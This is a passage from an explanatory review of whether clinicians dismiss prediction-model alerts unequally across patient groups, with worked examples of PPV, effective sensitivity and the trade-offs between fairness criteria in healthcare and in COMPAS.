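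The definition fits less easily when clinicians cannot recognise the group at the bedside. For example, a nurse usually doesn't know which patients come from poor neighbourhoods, and so can't learn to distrust alerts about them in particular. But these patients may be concentrated on certain wards or in certain hospitals. If alerts are less reliable there, staff will learn to distrust all alerts, and a comparison across the whole health system will show more dismissals for poorer patients, even though nobody treated two patients on the same ward differently.

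Clinicians may also distrust alerts that are reliable. At the Boston hospitals described earlier, sepsis alerts about patients under 34 were right more often than alerts about patients over 69. A doctor who knows that sepsis is rare in young people might reasonably guess the reverse and dismiss the more reliable alerts. Bohren and colleagues call this inaccurate statistical discrimination. It does not fit the definition of dismissal bias, because the alerts are not systematically wrong for the young. Equalising the PPV would not necessarily help, since the doctor's belief did not come from the PPV.

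Nobody could tell from override records alone whether this doctor held a false belief or cared less about young patients. Bohren and colleagues prove this point in general, and show that researchers who assume people's beliefs are accurate will mistake false beliefs for prejudice. They recommend asking people what they believe, or giving them correct information and seeing whether their decisions change. A hospital could ask its nurses what share of alerts is true for each group, compare their answers with the measured PPV, and then tell them the real figures. If the gap between groups in how nurses respond to alerts then closed, false beliefs were probably the cause.

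False beliefs can last a long time when people get little feedback on their decisions. Clinicians get some feedback when a patient visibly deteriorates after they dismiss an alert, but they may not connect the two if they dismissed it the day before.

### Effective sensitivity

A model's sensitivity does not show how many of its true alerts anyone acted on. Effective sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who are both alerted and acted on:

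- Effective sensitivity = sensitivity × response rate to true alerts

To see how much dismissal could matter, suppose clinicians act on alerts at a rate equal to the PPV, as most students did in the laboratory study by Bliss and colleagues. Suppose also they cannot tell true alerts from false ones, so they act on both at the same rate. In the worked example, the model has a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, and 200 patients in A and 100 in B have the condition.

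| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 160 | 80 |
| Response rate if clinicians use each group's PPV | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| Patients with the condition who are acted on | 107 | 38 |
| Effective sensitivity | 53% | 38% |
| Response rate if clinicians use the pooled PPV | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Patients with the condition who are acted on | 94 | 47 |
| Effective sensitivity | 47% | 47% |

If clinicians know the PPV of each group, a patient with the condition has a 53% chance of receiving a response in group A and a 38% chance in group B. The model satisfies equalised odds, but the resulting care is unequal. If clinicians cannot tell the groups apart, they respond at the pooled rate, and the chance is 47% in both groups.

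Clinicians respond to 240 alerts in both scenarios, but with the pooled rate more of those responses go to group B, where an alert is less likely to be true. They respond to about nine more true alerts in B and about 13 fewer in A, so the hospital finds about four fewer patients in total.

All these figures assume that the response rate equals the PPV, and other plausible rules give very different results. Staff on the CHARTwatch ward responded to alerts far more often than this rule predicts. If clinicians answered 70% of alerts in both groups, effective sensitivity would be 56% in each. Some students in the study by Bliss and colleagues answered either all alarms or none. If clinicians answered every alert from groups with a PPV above 50% and no others, effective sensitivity would be 80% in A and zero in B. With a cut-off of 40%, it would be 80% in both.

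People may not become more cautious when false alarms are common. In a laboratory study of an automated mine-detection aid, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), participants who had not been told the aid's false-alarm rate were more inclined to report a mine when the aid raised many false alarms than when it raised few. Participants who knew the rate were almost equally inclined to report a mine in both cases. Clinicians, too, often do not know how many of their alerts are false.

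## Whether clinicians dismiss alerts unequally across patient groups

Studies of how clinicians respond to alerts for patients of different races have found small gaps or none. Gaps between women and men are sometimes wider, though partly because the two groups trigger different alerts. None of these studies measured how often the alerts were right for each group, so they can't show whether clinicians ignore a group's alerts because those alerts are less reliable.

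### Race in Alabama and New York

James Cimino's *Racial Disparity in Clinical Alert Overrides* (AMIA medical informatics symposium, 2021) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 5,120,114 alert events at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Clinicians overrode 82.27% of alerts for Black patients and 81.30% for white patients. The gap is only about one percentage point, but clinicians followed so few alerts that the rate at which they followed them was about 5% lower for Black patients (17.7% against 18.7%).

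Cimino also compared the two groups alert by alert. Some differences were statistically significant, as expected with so much data, but they were generally small. Clinicians mostly gave similar reasons for overriding alerts in both groups. Individual clinicians varied widely. Cimino concluded that racist behaviour, if present, was not widely systemic, and that the variation between clinicians needed closer study.

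A hospital can have a small average gap in override rates even if a few of its clinicians are seriously biased. Suppose one clinician in 20 overrode 95% of alerts for Black patients and 75% for white patients, while the rest overrode alerts for both groups at the same rate. The hospital's overall gap would be one point. But a clinician who had seen few alerts for one group could show a wide gap purely by chance. A hospital could tell bias from chance by checking whether the same clinicians show the gap year after year.

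A few clinicians can also account for a large share of alerts. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the kidney-related alerts. Those 40 overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the other prescribers overrode 70%. If the 40 mostly treated patients of one race, alerts for patients of that race would have a higher override rate even if no prescriber treated patients differently by race.

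Viswanadham and colleagues tried to separate such influences in their study of primary care in New York. It covered 96 different alerts, 512 clinicians and 258,254 patients in one year before the COVID-19 pandemic and one year after its acute phase. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of alerts, for example by placing an order, and closed, acknowledged or postponed the rest. At that rate, the 2% relative gap between Black and white patients comes to about one alert in 400. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the team controlled for which alert appeared.

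To control for differences between alerts, the statistical model gives each of the 96 alerts its own baseline response rate. It then estimates whether clinicians respond less often than that baseline when the patient is Black. This prevents an alert that clinicians ignore for everybody from making them appear less responsive to the group that receives it most often.

The controlled analysis is a sensible way to look for clinicians who treat patients differently, but it could miss dismissal bias. Its result is an average over all 96 alerts, so if clinicians distrusted one alert when it concerned Black patients and acted more readily on another, the two effects could cancel out. An alert that goes almost entirely to one group also adds very little to the comparison, because few patients from other groups receive it. If clinicians ignored such an alert because it was usually wrong, that group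 would lose out, but the effect would barely show in the results.

The team did not also give each clinician a baseline, and accounted for differences between clinicians only in the margins of error. A group could therefore still appear to be at a disadvantage because its doctors respond less to all their patients' alerts, or a real disadvantage could be hidden because its doctors are unusually responsive.

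The groups differed far more in the alerts they received than in how clinicians responded. Relative to preventive care reminders, alerts about social circumstances were about 2.5 times as common for Black patients as for white patients, and alerts about medication safety were less than half as common. Screening alerts were 12 times as common for women as for men. Unequal exposure may be appropriate where needs differ, but patients from the most socially vulnerable neighbourhoods were less likely than others to trigger alerts about social circumstances, which suggests that these alerts may miss the people they are meant for.

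The team also estimated how much the mix of alerts contributed to unequal responses. They multiplied how strongly race predicts the type of alert by how strongly the type of alert predicts a response. For alerts about social circumstances, this gave an odds ratio of about 1.8 × 10²⁸, where 1 would mean no effect, which is too large to be real. These alerts were the rarest type, and almost none concerned Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. With so few cases, a model's estimate can grow without limit, and multiplying it by another large number inflates the result further.

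Viswanadham and colleagues warn that this estimate may be unstable. They used the same method to estimate that the alerts women received lowered their odds of a response to about 0.31 times those of men. The direction of this effect is believable because women received many more screening alerts, but its size deserves little weight.

The remaining 6% gap between women and men is also hard to interpret, because it is measured within six broad categories of alert, and women and men may receive different alerts within a category. The screening category, for example, probably includes reminders about mammograms and cervical tests, which few or no men receive. Both this gap and the racial gap are small next to the differences between types of visit and between departments. Clinicians acted on 28% fewer alerts at follow-up visits than at otherwise similar preventive visits, and those in family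 medicine acted on about 45% more than those in internal medicine.

### Ethnicity and sex in New Zealand

Leitch, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice*, studied a system that checks for ten risks, such as a patient with failing kidneys taking the diabetes drug metformin. Clinicians at 66 practices received an email at the start of each session listing their patients at risk. A computer program then scanned the patients' notes for signs that the clinician had acted, and a doctor and a pharmacist read the unclear ones. The analysis covered 1,611 alerts.

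Clinicians acted on 49.3% of alerts for European patients, 46.9% for Māori patients and 51.2% for Pasifika patients (those who identify with Pacific island peoples). After the team adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and the number of diagnoses and medicines, the odds of action were 12% lower for both Māori and Pasifika patients than for Europeans, but neither result was statistically significant. For Māori patients, the margin of error runs from about 11 points below the European action rate to about five points above it. A gap ten times as wide as the one in Alabama is well within that range.

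The abstract nevertheless concludes that clinicians "appear to take less action" for Māori and Pasifika patients. That is too strong for these numbers.

The gap between the sexes was clearer. Clinicians acted on 54.9% of alerts for men and 45.6% of alerts for women. Leitch and colleagues suggest that bias may play a part. They adjusted for patients' characteristics but not for the type of alert, and two of the ten alerts apply only to women and girls aged 10 to 59 who take valproate, an epilepsy drug that can cause birth defects. Clinicians acted on 111 of those 341 alerts. Without them, the action rate for women rises to 52.3% and the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to 2.5, which could easily be due to chance.

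The valproate alerts still matter for fairness. Some doctors may have had good reasons to leave the prescription unchanged, such as when no other drug controlled the patient's seizures. Others may have underestimated the risk to a future pregnancy, and only women would bear the consequences. Comparing men and women who trigger the same alert cannot detect that kind of neglect.

Clinicians learning to distrust the alerts is unlikely to explain any of these gaps. Only 36 of the 1,647 alerts checked against the records were factually wrong, so clinicians had few errors to learn from. They may still have found many correct alerts unhelpful.

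The study also counted 253 of its 1,611 alerts as "no action" even though they never reached a clinician. To limit alert fatigue, the system notified clinicians of the same alert only once every three months. If the unsent alerts were more common in one group, clinicians would seem to dismiss that group's alerts more often when they had never received some of them.

### The patient's condition and history

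Clinicians consider the patient as well as the alert, and this can create or hide gaps between groups. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined 102,887 medication alerts at the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients, and the rate rose with each lower level of severity, reaching 68.6% for the least ill. The trend remained after the team adjusted for the type of alert, the type of drug and the doctor's specialty and rank. The rate also differed by the patient's complaint, at 86% for patients with cuts and 49% for those with nausea or vomiting.

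At the Birmingham hospital, Kennell and Cimino tested whether an early warning score, which measures how likely a patient is to need critical care, predicted overrides. It did for three alerts, but not for all of them. Severity therefore seems to influence only some decisions, as we would expect if clinicians judge whether each warning is relevant to the patient.

Whether clinicians override an alert can depend much more on the patient's history than on severity. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, studied warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Among 2,361 alerts at Sanford Health, a US health system, clinicians overrode about 60% if the patient had an earlier prescription for such a drug and 4% if not. They overrode slightly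 fewer alerts for women than for men (36% against 40%), the reverse of the pattern in New York and New Zealand, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were too few alerts for Black patients (two) and Asian patients (seven) to draw useful conclusions about race.

New and repeat users trigger the same warning, so controlling for the alert would not remove a difference like the one between them. If one group contained more repeat users, clinicians would override more of its alerts even if they ignored group membership. A group that arrives at hospital sicker should have fewer overrides. If clinicians were also biased against that group, the two effects could cancel out and leave equal override rates.

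The difference can also favour a minority group. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing* compared two kinds of alert with a baseline period in which Black patients had about twice the odds of being tested that white patients had. When alerts prompted clinicians to test selected patients, the difference barely changed. When alerts prompted them to offer testing to everyone, clinicians tested all racial and ethnic groups at similar rates after an alert. A plausible explanation is that clinicians used race as a clue to the risk of infection when they had to judge who needed a test, and stopped when they no longer had to make that judgement.

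That result is encouraging for screening, where offering everyone the same test can make sense. A hospital can't handle sepsis alerts this way, because a nurse has to use some judgement to choose which of several patients to see first.

### Responses to prediction models

All the comparisons so far concern rules and reminders. There is less evidence about prediction models, and it suggests that dismissals are a poor measure of whether clinicians neglect patients.

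Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* often dismissed the Epic sepsis alert because it contradicted their own assessment. They also dismissed it when they were not on the team in charge of the patient, or when colleagues were already evaluating the patient for sepsis. Such redundant alerts count as dismissed even though the patient is getting the right care.

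A high override rate could make a well-treated group look badly treated. Suppose staff recognise sepsis sooner in white patients than in Black patients. More of the alerts about white patients will then arrive after staff have begun evaluating them, and clinicians will dismiss more of those alerts. A hospital that looked only at overrides might conclude that white patients were the neglected group.

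Unequal dismissal of alerts is a realistic concern. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* studied a hospital where staff themselves call for an urgent evaluation when a patient meets certain criteria. Staff were less likely to start one for Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with limited English. This is evidence of unequal attention without a prediction model, but it doesn't show how the same staff would respond to an alert, which might widen or narrow the gap.

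A better measure is how much an alert changes what clinicians do. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* describes a randomised trial that included 20,506 patients with cancer. A model predicted which patients were at high risk of dying, and the system prompted their clinicians to talk with them about their wishes for care. The share of encounters with high-risk patients that included such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The difference of about ten percentage points is the effect of the programme, excluding conversations that clinicians would have had anyway.

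The trial's main result combines all high-risk patients. A hospital that introduced a similar system in stages could calculate the increase in conversations separately for each group. If the rate rose by 12 percentage points for white patients and four for Black patients, the prompts would have widened a gap in care. To learn why clinicians responded differently, the hospital would also need to know how accurate the predictions were in each group.

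Evidence on accuracy by group is easier to find than evidence on dismissal. Wong and colleagues audited the second Epic sepsis model for fairness and found that its performance in each group closely followed the group's rate of sepsis, which was higher in older, male, white and non-Hispanic patients. They found no major departures from this pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. If the PPV is lower for groups in which sepsis is rarer, dismissal bias could arise at these hospitals. The audit did not examine whether staff responded less to those groups' alerts.

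### How to test whether dismissal follows PPV

A group's PPV and its response rate, the share of its alerts on which clinicians act, can move together without any dismissal bias, so comparing them is not a reliable test for that bias. For example, in the hypothetical hospital described earlier, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90% in both groups. Clinicians there who look at the patient might act on 80% of true alerts and 30% of false ones, whichever group the patient belongs to.

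| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| True alerts acted on | 128 of 160 | 64 of 80 |
| False alerts acted on | 24 of 80 | 27 of 90 |
| Response rate to all alerts | 152/240 = 63% | 91/170 = 54% |
| Effective sensitivity | 128/200 = 64% | 64/100 = 64% |

Clinicians respond to a smaller share of group B's alerts because more of them are false, but a sick patient has the same chance of a response in both groups. The study therefore has to compare responses to true alerts. If clinicians acted on 80% of the true alerts in A and 60% in B, sick patients in B would be at a disadvantage.

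The researchers would need an alert whose accuracy they can check later, such as one for sepsis, and patient groups that clinicians can recognise at the bedside. The alert should preferably predict a condition that a quick response does not prevent. Otherwise, true alerts will look false most often in the group that receives the best care, because the predicted condition never develops.

The study should begin before the alert goes live. For a few months, the software would calculate predictions without showing them to anyone. This would give the PPV for each group and show how often clinicians act unprompted. After the launch, researchers would follow each clinician's responses month by month. For true alerts, they could fit a model such as this:

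- Log-odds of a response = clinician + patient's group + patient's condition + β × (share of this clinician's past alerts about the same group that were true) + γ × (share of this clinician's past alerts about other patients that were true)

If dismissal bias is occurring, β should be positive and larger than γ, because clinicians would learn mainly from past errors about the same group. If the two were about equal, unreliable alerts would be causing clinicians to distrust the system in general. If both were near zero but clinicians still responded less to one group, the cause would probably be something other than the alerts' accuracy, such as prejudice or a false belief about the group. The "clinician" term gives each clinician a separate baseline, which the New York analysis lacked.

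Other factors might still vary with past accuracy. For example, a clinician who moves to a busier ward could see more false alerts and also have less time to respond. An experiment would separate these effects better. The hospital could improve the alert's PPV for the group with the lowest value, one ward at a time in random order, and track whether responses to that group's true alerts recover.

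The simplest way to do this would be to raise the group's threshold, but that would also remove the alerts about lower-risk patients, leaving sicker patients to whom clinicians respond more readily anyway. Researchers should therefore compare responses before and after the change only for patients whose risk is above the higher threshold. They should also track responses to alerts about the other groups. If staff become more responsive to everyone, the likely reason is that they have fewer alerts to deal with. An improvement only in the group with the more accurate alerts would be much stronger evidence that distrust had been the problem.

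Clinicians are sometimes right not to respond to an alert, so reviewers would need to read a sample of charts from each group to judge whether the alerts needed a response. This seems feasible, since reviewers agreed well on which overrides were appropriate in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers should not know the patient's group, in case they share the clinicians' biases.

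One ward would not provide enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between response rates of 70% and 60%, researchers need about 350 true alerts in each group. On a ward like the one in Toronto, with two or three alerts a day of which 27% are true, collecting them would take about three years if the two groups were the same size, and much longer if one were a small minority. Tracking changes over time would require even more data. A group of hospitals that use the same model could probably collect enough within a year or two, and most of the data needed are already in their records.

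## Why equal error rates, equal predictive values and calibration come apart

In the worked example, equal error rates led to unequal predictive values because the condition was more common in one group. The same conflict arises in most hospitals. Calibration also conflicts with each criterion, though less completely than many summaries suggest.

### From the base rate to the PPV

Call a group's base rate *p*, and write FPR for the false-positive rate. Out of all the patients in the group, a share *p* × sensitivity have the condition and trigger an alert, and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR trigger an alert without having it. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

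- PPV = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

The relation is easier to use as odds:

- PPV / (1 − PPV) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × sensitivity / FPR

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely a patient with the condition is to trigger an alert as a patient without it. In the worked example it is 80/10 = 8 in both groups. The odds of having the condition are 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B, so the odds that an alert is true are 2 to 1 in A (66.7%) and 8 to 9 in B (47.1%).

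Small differences in base rate change the PPV most when the condition is rare. With a likelihood ratio of 8, raising the base rate from 20% to 21% raises the PPV only from 66.7% to 68.0%, but raising it from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the PPV, from 7.5% to 14.0%.

A difference in the likelihood ratio can outweigh a difference in base rate. This explains why sepsis alerts at the Boston hospitals were more reliable for younger patients, even though sepsis was rarer among them. Calculated from the figures that Tuttle and colleagues reported, the likelihood ratio was about 40 for younger patients and about 2 for older ones.

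Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the formula to isolate the false-positive rate:

- FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, they must have different false-positive rates. With sensitivity still at 80%, group B's false-positive rate would have to fall to 4.4% (1/9 × 1/2 × 80%) for its PPV to match A's 66.7%. The model would then raise 40 false alerts about B instead of 90.

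Raising B's threshold probably wouldn't bring its PPV up to A's without also removing some of the 80 true alerts. To keep them all, the hospital would need a model that distinguishes sick from healthy patients much better in B than in A, with a likelihood ratio of 18 rather than 8. The hospital could instead equalize the PPVs by making the alerts about A worse. If A's false-positive rate rose to 22.5%, both groups would have a PPV of 47.1%, but A would have 100 more false alerts and B would be no better off.

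The full version of predictive value parity, which also requires equal NPV, leaves even less room. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use the fact that a group's base rate is an average of two rates, the share of alerted patients who have the condition and the share of the others who have it. Once both shares are fixed, the base rate determines how many patients can have an alert:

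- Share of patients with an alert = (*p* − (1 − NPV)) / (PPV − (1 − NPV))

For B to match both of A's predictive values, the model would have to raise alerts about only 77 of its 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B now | B with A's PPV and the same sensitivity | B with A's PPV and NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 240 | 170 | 120 | 77 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
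| PPV | 66.7% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| NPV | 94.7% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 94.7% |

The last column looks perverse because B's NPV is currently better than A's, and the only way to bring it down to A's level is to miss more of B's sick patients. Under full parity, the group with the lower base rate will always have the lower sensitivity, as long as the model misses some sick patients.

The opposite happens to a group with a higher base rate. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) compares groups with base rates of 20% and 30%, starting with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both. Giving the second group the same predictive values as the first meant raising its sensitivity and nearly doubling its false-positive rate, from 20% to about 39%.

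### The COMPAS dispute

These results came from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its ratings had similar predictive values for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, the PPV was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova pointed out that 51% of the Black defendants reoffended, against 39% of the white defendants. This difference in reoffending rates would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the PPV and sensitivity had been identical for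 both groups.

### The theorem on calibration

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the predicted risks themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. In medical terms, they considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, as defined earlier.
- Balance for the negative class: patients without the condition have the same average predicted risk in both groups.
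- Balance for the positive class: patients with the condition have the same average predicted risk in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal specificity and equal sensitivity. According to the theorem, a model can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, assigning a risk of 100% to everyone who has the medical condition and 0% to everyone else.

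The proof rests on the fact that calibration fixes the total of the predicted risks. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the condition, calibrated risks must add up to 200, which makes the average risk equal to the base rate. Let *x* be the average risk of patients without the condition and *y* the average risk of patients with it. Then:

- (1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, so *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

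Suppose that in both groups of the worked example, patients with the condition have an average predicted risk (*y*) of 50%. For the risks to be calibrated, the average for patients without the condition (*x*) must be 12.5% in A and 5.6% in B, which violates balance for the negative class. The same conflict arises for every other value of *y* except 100%, where *x* is zero in both groups and prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, *x* is the same in both groups and the conflict disappears.

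Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. If a model nearly meets all three fairness conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem also covers simple alerts, because an alert sorts patients into two classes, and the share of patients in each class who have the medical condition can serve as that class's predicted risk.

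### What the theorem leaves possible

Rajkomar and colleagues overstate these results when they write that a model can have equal predictive values or satisfy equalised odds, but that "it is impossible for any model to satisfy both". A model can satisfy both if the condition is equally common in the two groups. The two criteria might therefore conflict seriously when a hospital compares age groups, but hardly at all when it compares men and women. The other exception, perfect prediction, is unachievable for a condition like sepsis, but a more accurate model reduces the conflict. If the worked example's model had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the PPV would be 96% in A and 91% in B, a gap of about five points instead of 20.

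A hospital can also equalise some of the measures and let others differ. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, notes that PPV and sensitivity can both be equal across groups if false-positive rates and NPVs are allowed to differ. This combination is attractive where dismissal bias is a concern, because effective sensitivity is then the same in both groups if clinicians respond to alerts in proportion to their PPV. It is hard to achieve in practice because the model has to be considerably more accurate for the group with the lower base rate.

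Calibration and equalised odds can coexist too, as long as they apply to different outputs of the model. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration of the predicted risks and equal error rates only of the alerts that result from them. The worked example can meet both requirements. Suppose the model gives these risks:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
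| Predicted risk of patients with an alert | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| Predicted risk of patients without an alert | 5.3% | 2.4% |

These risks are calibrated within each group, because they equal the shares of patients who have the condition. With a 20% threshold for everybody, the model raises the same alerts as in the worked example, which satisfy equalised odds. The theorem still holds, because patients with the condition have an average predicted risk of 54% in A and 38% in B. Paulus and Kent are therefore wrong to write that a well-calibrated model will never have the same sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold in groups with different outcome rates.

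Reich and Vijaykumar proved that this arrangement is possible only if, in each group, the PPV is at least as high as the threshold and the share of patients without an alert who have the condition is below it. In the worked example, any threshold between 5.3% and 47.1% works. A hospital that wanted alerts only above a 60% risk could not use these risks, because nobody in B would trigger an alert. Even when the arrangement is possible, designers may have to make the predictions less accurate than they could be.

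In 2019, Pfohl and colleagues suggested both predictive values and calibration as alternatives to error rates, but the two differ in what a hospital must give up. If the hospital chooses full predictive value parity, it has to abandon equalised odds whenever base rates differ and the model is imperfect. If it chooses calibration, it may be able to keep equalised odds, but the PPV and the reliability of the alerts that clinicians see will still differ between groups.

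### Calibrated risks with unequal PPV

A calibrated model can have unequal PPVs across groups even if it uses the same threshold for everyone. Suppose a hospital alerts staff to every patient with a risk of at least 25%, and the model raises 100 alerts for each of two new groups, also called A and B. Each of these patients has a risk of either 30% or 70%, which the model predicts correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
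|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients with a 30% risk | 50 | 90 |
| Alerted patients with a 70% risk | 50 | 10 |
| Alerted patients who have the condition | 15 + 35 = 50 | 27 + 7 = 34 |
| PPV | 50% | 34% |

When risks are calibrated, the PPV is the average predicted risk of the patients above the threshold, so it depends on how far above the threshold those patients are as well as on where the threshold is. In this example, more of A's patients are far above it.

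Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examine the same effect in police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, even though they apply the same standard to both groups. The rate at which searches find contraband is an average over all searches, including those well above the threshold, which economists call infra-marginal, as well as those right at it, which they call marginal.

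The comparison can even suggest that the wrong group faces the lower threshold. In another hypothetical example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search one group at a lower threshold than the other (25% against 30%), yet find contraband in a larger share of that group's searches (44% against 39%). They also found the problem in data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Likewise, a hospital can't infer from one group's lower PPV that it set a lower threshold for that group, or from equal PPVs that its thresholds are the same.

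Infra-marginality can occur even when base rates are equal. Suppose each group in the hospital example has another 900 patients below the threshold, of whom 50 have the condition in A and 66 in B. The base rate is then 10% in both groups, but the PPV is still 50% in A and 34% in B. Sensitivity is also 50% in A and 34% in B, because each group has 100 sick patients and the alerts identify 50 of them in A and 34 in B. Equal base rates make it possible for a model to satisfy every criterion at once, but they do not guarantee it.

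Switching from equal predictive values to equal error rates would not solve a hospital's problem, because false-positive rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain this in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They prefer to apply one threshold to everyone, using the most accurate risk estimates available, and accept that other measures will then differ between groups.

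To raise B's PPV to 50% in this example, the hospital could stop alerting staff to 80 of the 90 patients in B with a 30% risk, while still alerting them to patients in A with the same risk. Benger and Ligett developed a method that finds the best rule of this kind, which sometimes involves choosing at random among patients with the same score.

Whether unequal PPVs lead to dismissal may depend on what the alert displays. If it shows the predicted risk, a nurse can learn that "30%" is accurate for patients in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that calibration justifies treating people with the same score alike. But if the alert only warns of high risk, the nurse will find that it is right half the time for A and a third of the time for B. Calibration would then do little to keep the nurse from distrusting B's alerts.

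### Equal PPV with miscalibrated risks

The converse is also possible. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients in each group, giving 50 of them a 60% risk and the other 50 a 40% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 60% who have the condition | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 40% who have the condition | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
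| PPV | 50% | 50% |

The predictions are correct for A, but in B the patients with lower predicted risk are more often sick. Comparing only PPVs would not reveal this. If staff had time to see just 50 patients in each group and started with those at highest predicted risk, they would find 30 sick patients in A and 20 in B. Equal PPV among all alerts is therefore a poor safeguard when staff have time for only some of them.

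Calibration doesn't guarantee useful predictions either. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the problem to redlining, in which a bank judges loan applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's scores can be calibrated and still lead it to reject many people who would repay. In a hospital, a model with little information about a group might give every member the group's base rate, say 10%. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 20% the model would never raise an alert for any of them.

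Chouldechova uses a weaker definition of calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group, even if that frequency doesn't equal the score. This definition suits products such as the Epic sepsis score, which is not a probability. A hospital could check whether patients with a score of 25 develop sepsis equally often in each group without converting the scores into risks.

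### Which criterion a good model will meet

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model for every group will usually perform better in some groups than in others. Which performance measures differ depends on why the groups differ.

Sometimes a disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms and test results in both. A model that does not use group membership will then have equal sensitivity and specificity in the two groups at any threshold. But its risks will not be calibrated within each group, because they will be too low for the group in which the disease is more common and too high for the other. The worked example had this problem when the model gave every alerted patient a risk of 58.5%. Adding group membership to the model can correct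 the risks but may make the error rates unequal.

If patients with the same symptoms and test results have the same risk in both groups, but high-risk results are more common in one, the best model will be calibrated in both without using group membership. Its error rates will generally differ between the groups.

Real groups can differ in both ways at once. For the sepsis model in Boston, specificity was far higher in younger patients than in older patients. Unless the model uses age, a difference that large means age affects more than how common sepsis is. Older patients without sepsis probably have more abnormal results like those seen in sepsis.

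## The argument for predictive values or calibration, premise by premise

A hospital that cannot equalise every measure must choose among them, and the danger of dismissal is one reason to prefer predictive values or calibration to error rates. The two papers that give this advice do so in only a few sentences and omit most of the reasoning.

### What the two papers recommend

Rajkomar and colleagues link each kind of equal performance to a harm it addresses. If a model misses more patients in a protected group, those patients lose the chance of early help, so sensitivity should be equal. If false alarms lead to harm, such as an unnecessary biopsy, specificity should be equal. If the PPV is lower for one group, clinicians may learn to act less on alerts for that group, so equal PPV is desirable.

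A single early-warning system could cause all three harms, and the remedies can conflict. For example, lowering a group's threshold to catch more of its patients also adds false alarms. Rajkomar and colleagues point out that a designer can achieve equalised odds by making the model less accurate for the better-served group, which helps nobody. They leave the choice to clinical and ethical judgement.

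Pfohl and colleagues studied 129,633 patients at Stanford's hospitals in 2019, and predicted who would die there and who would stay a week or longer. They defend equalised odds for these tasks. They also propose a stricter version for individuals, which requires that a patient's prediction would be the same if they had belonged to another group, provided their outcome would also have been the same. They mention dismissal bias in only one sentence of the discussion, where they write that predictive values or calibration "may be more appropriate", but they did not test this.

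In their data, the choice would matter more across age groups than across racial and ethnic groups. About 0.7% of patients under 45 died in hospital, compared with 3.6% of those aged 65 or over. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both age groups would have a PPV of about 5% for the younger patients and 23% for the older ones. Death rates for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients were much closer, between 1.9% and 2.5%, so the same model's PPV would range only from about 13% to 17%.

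### Equal benefit within strata

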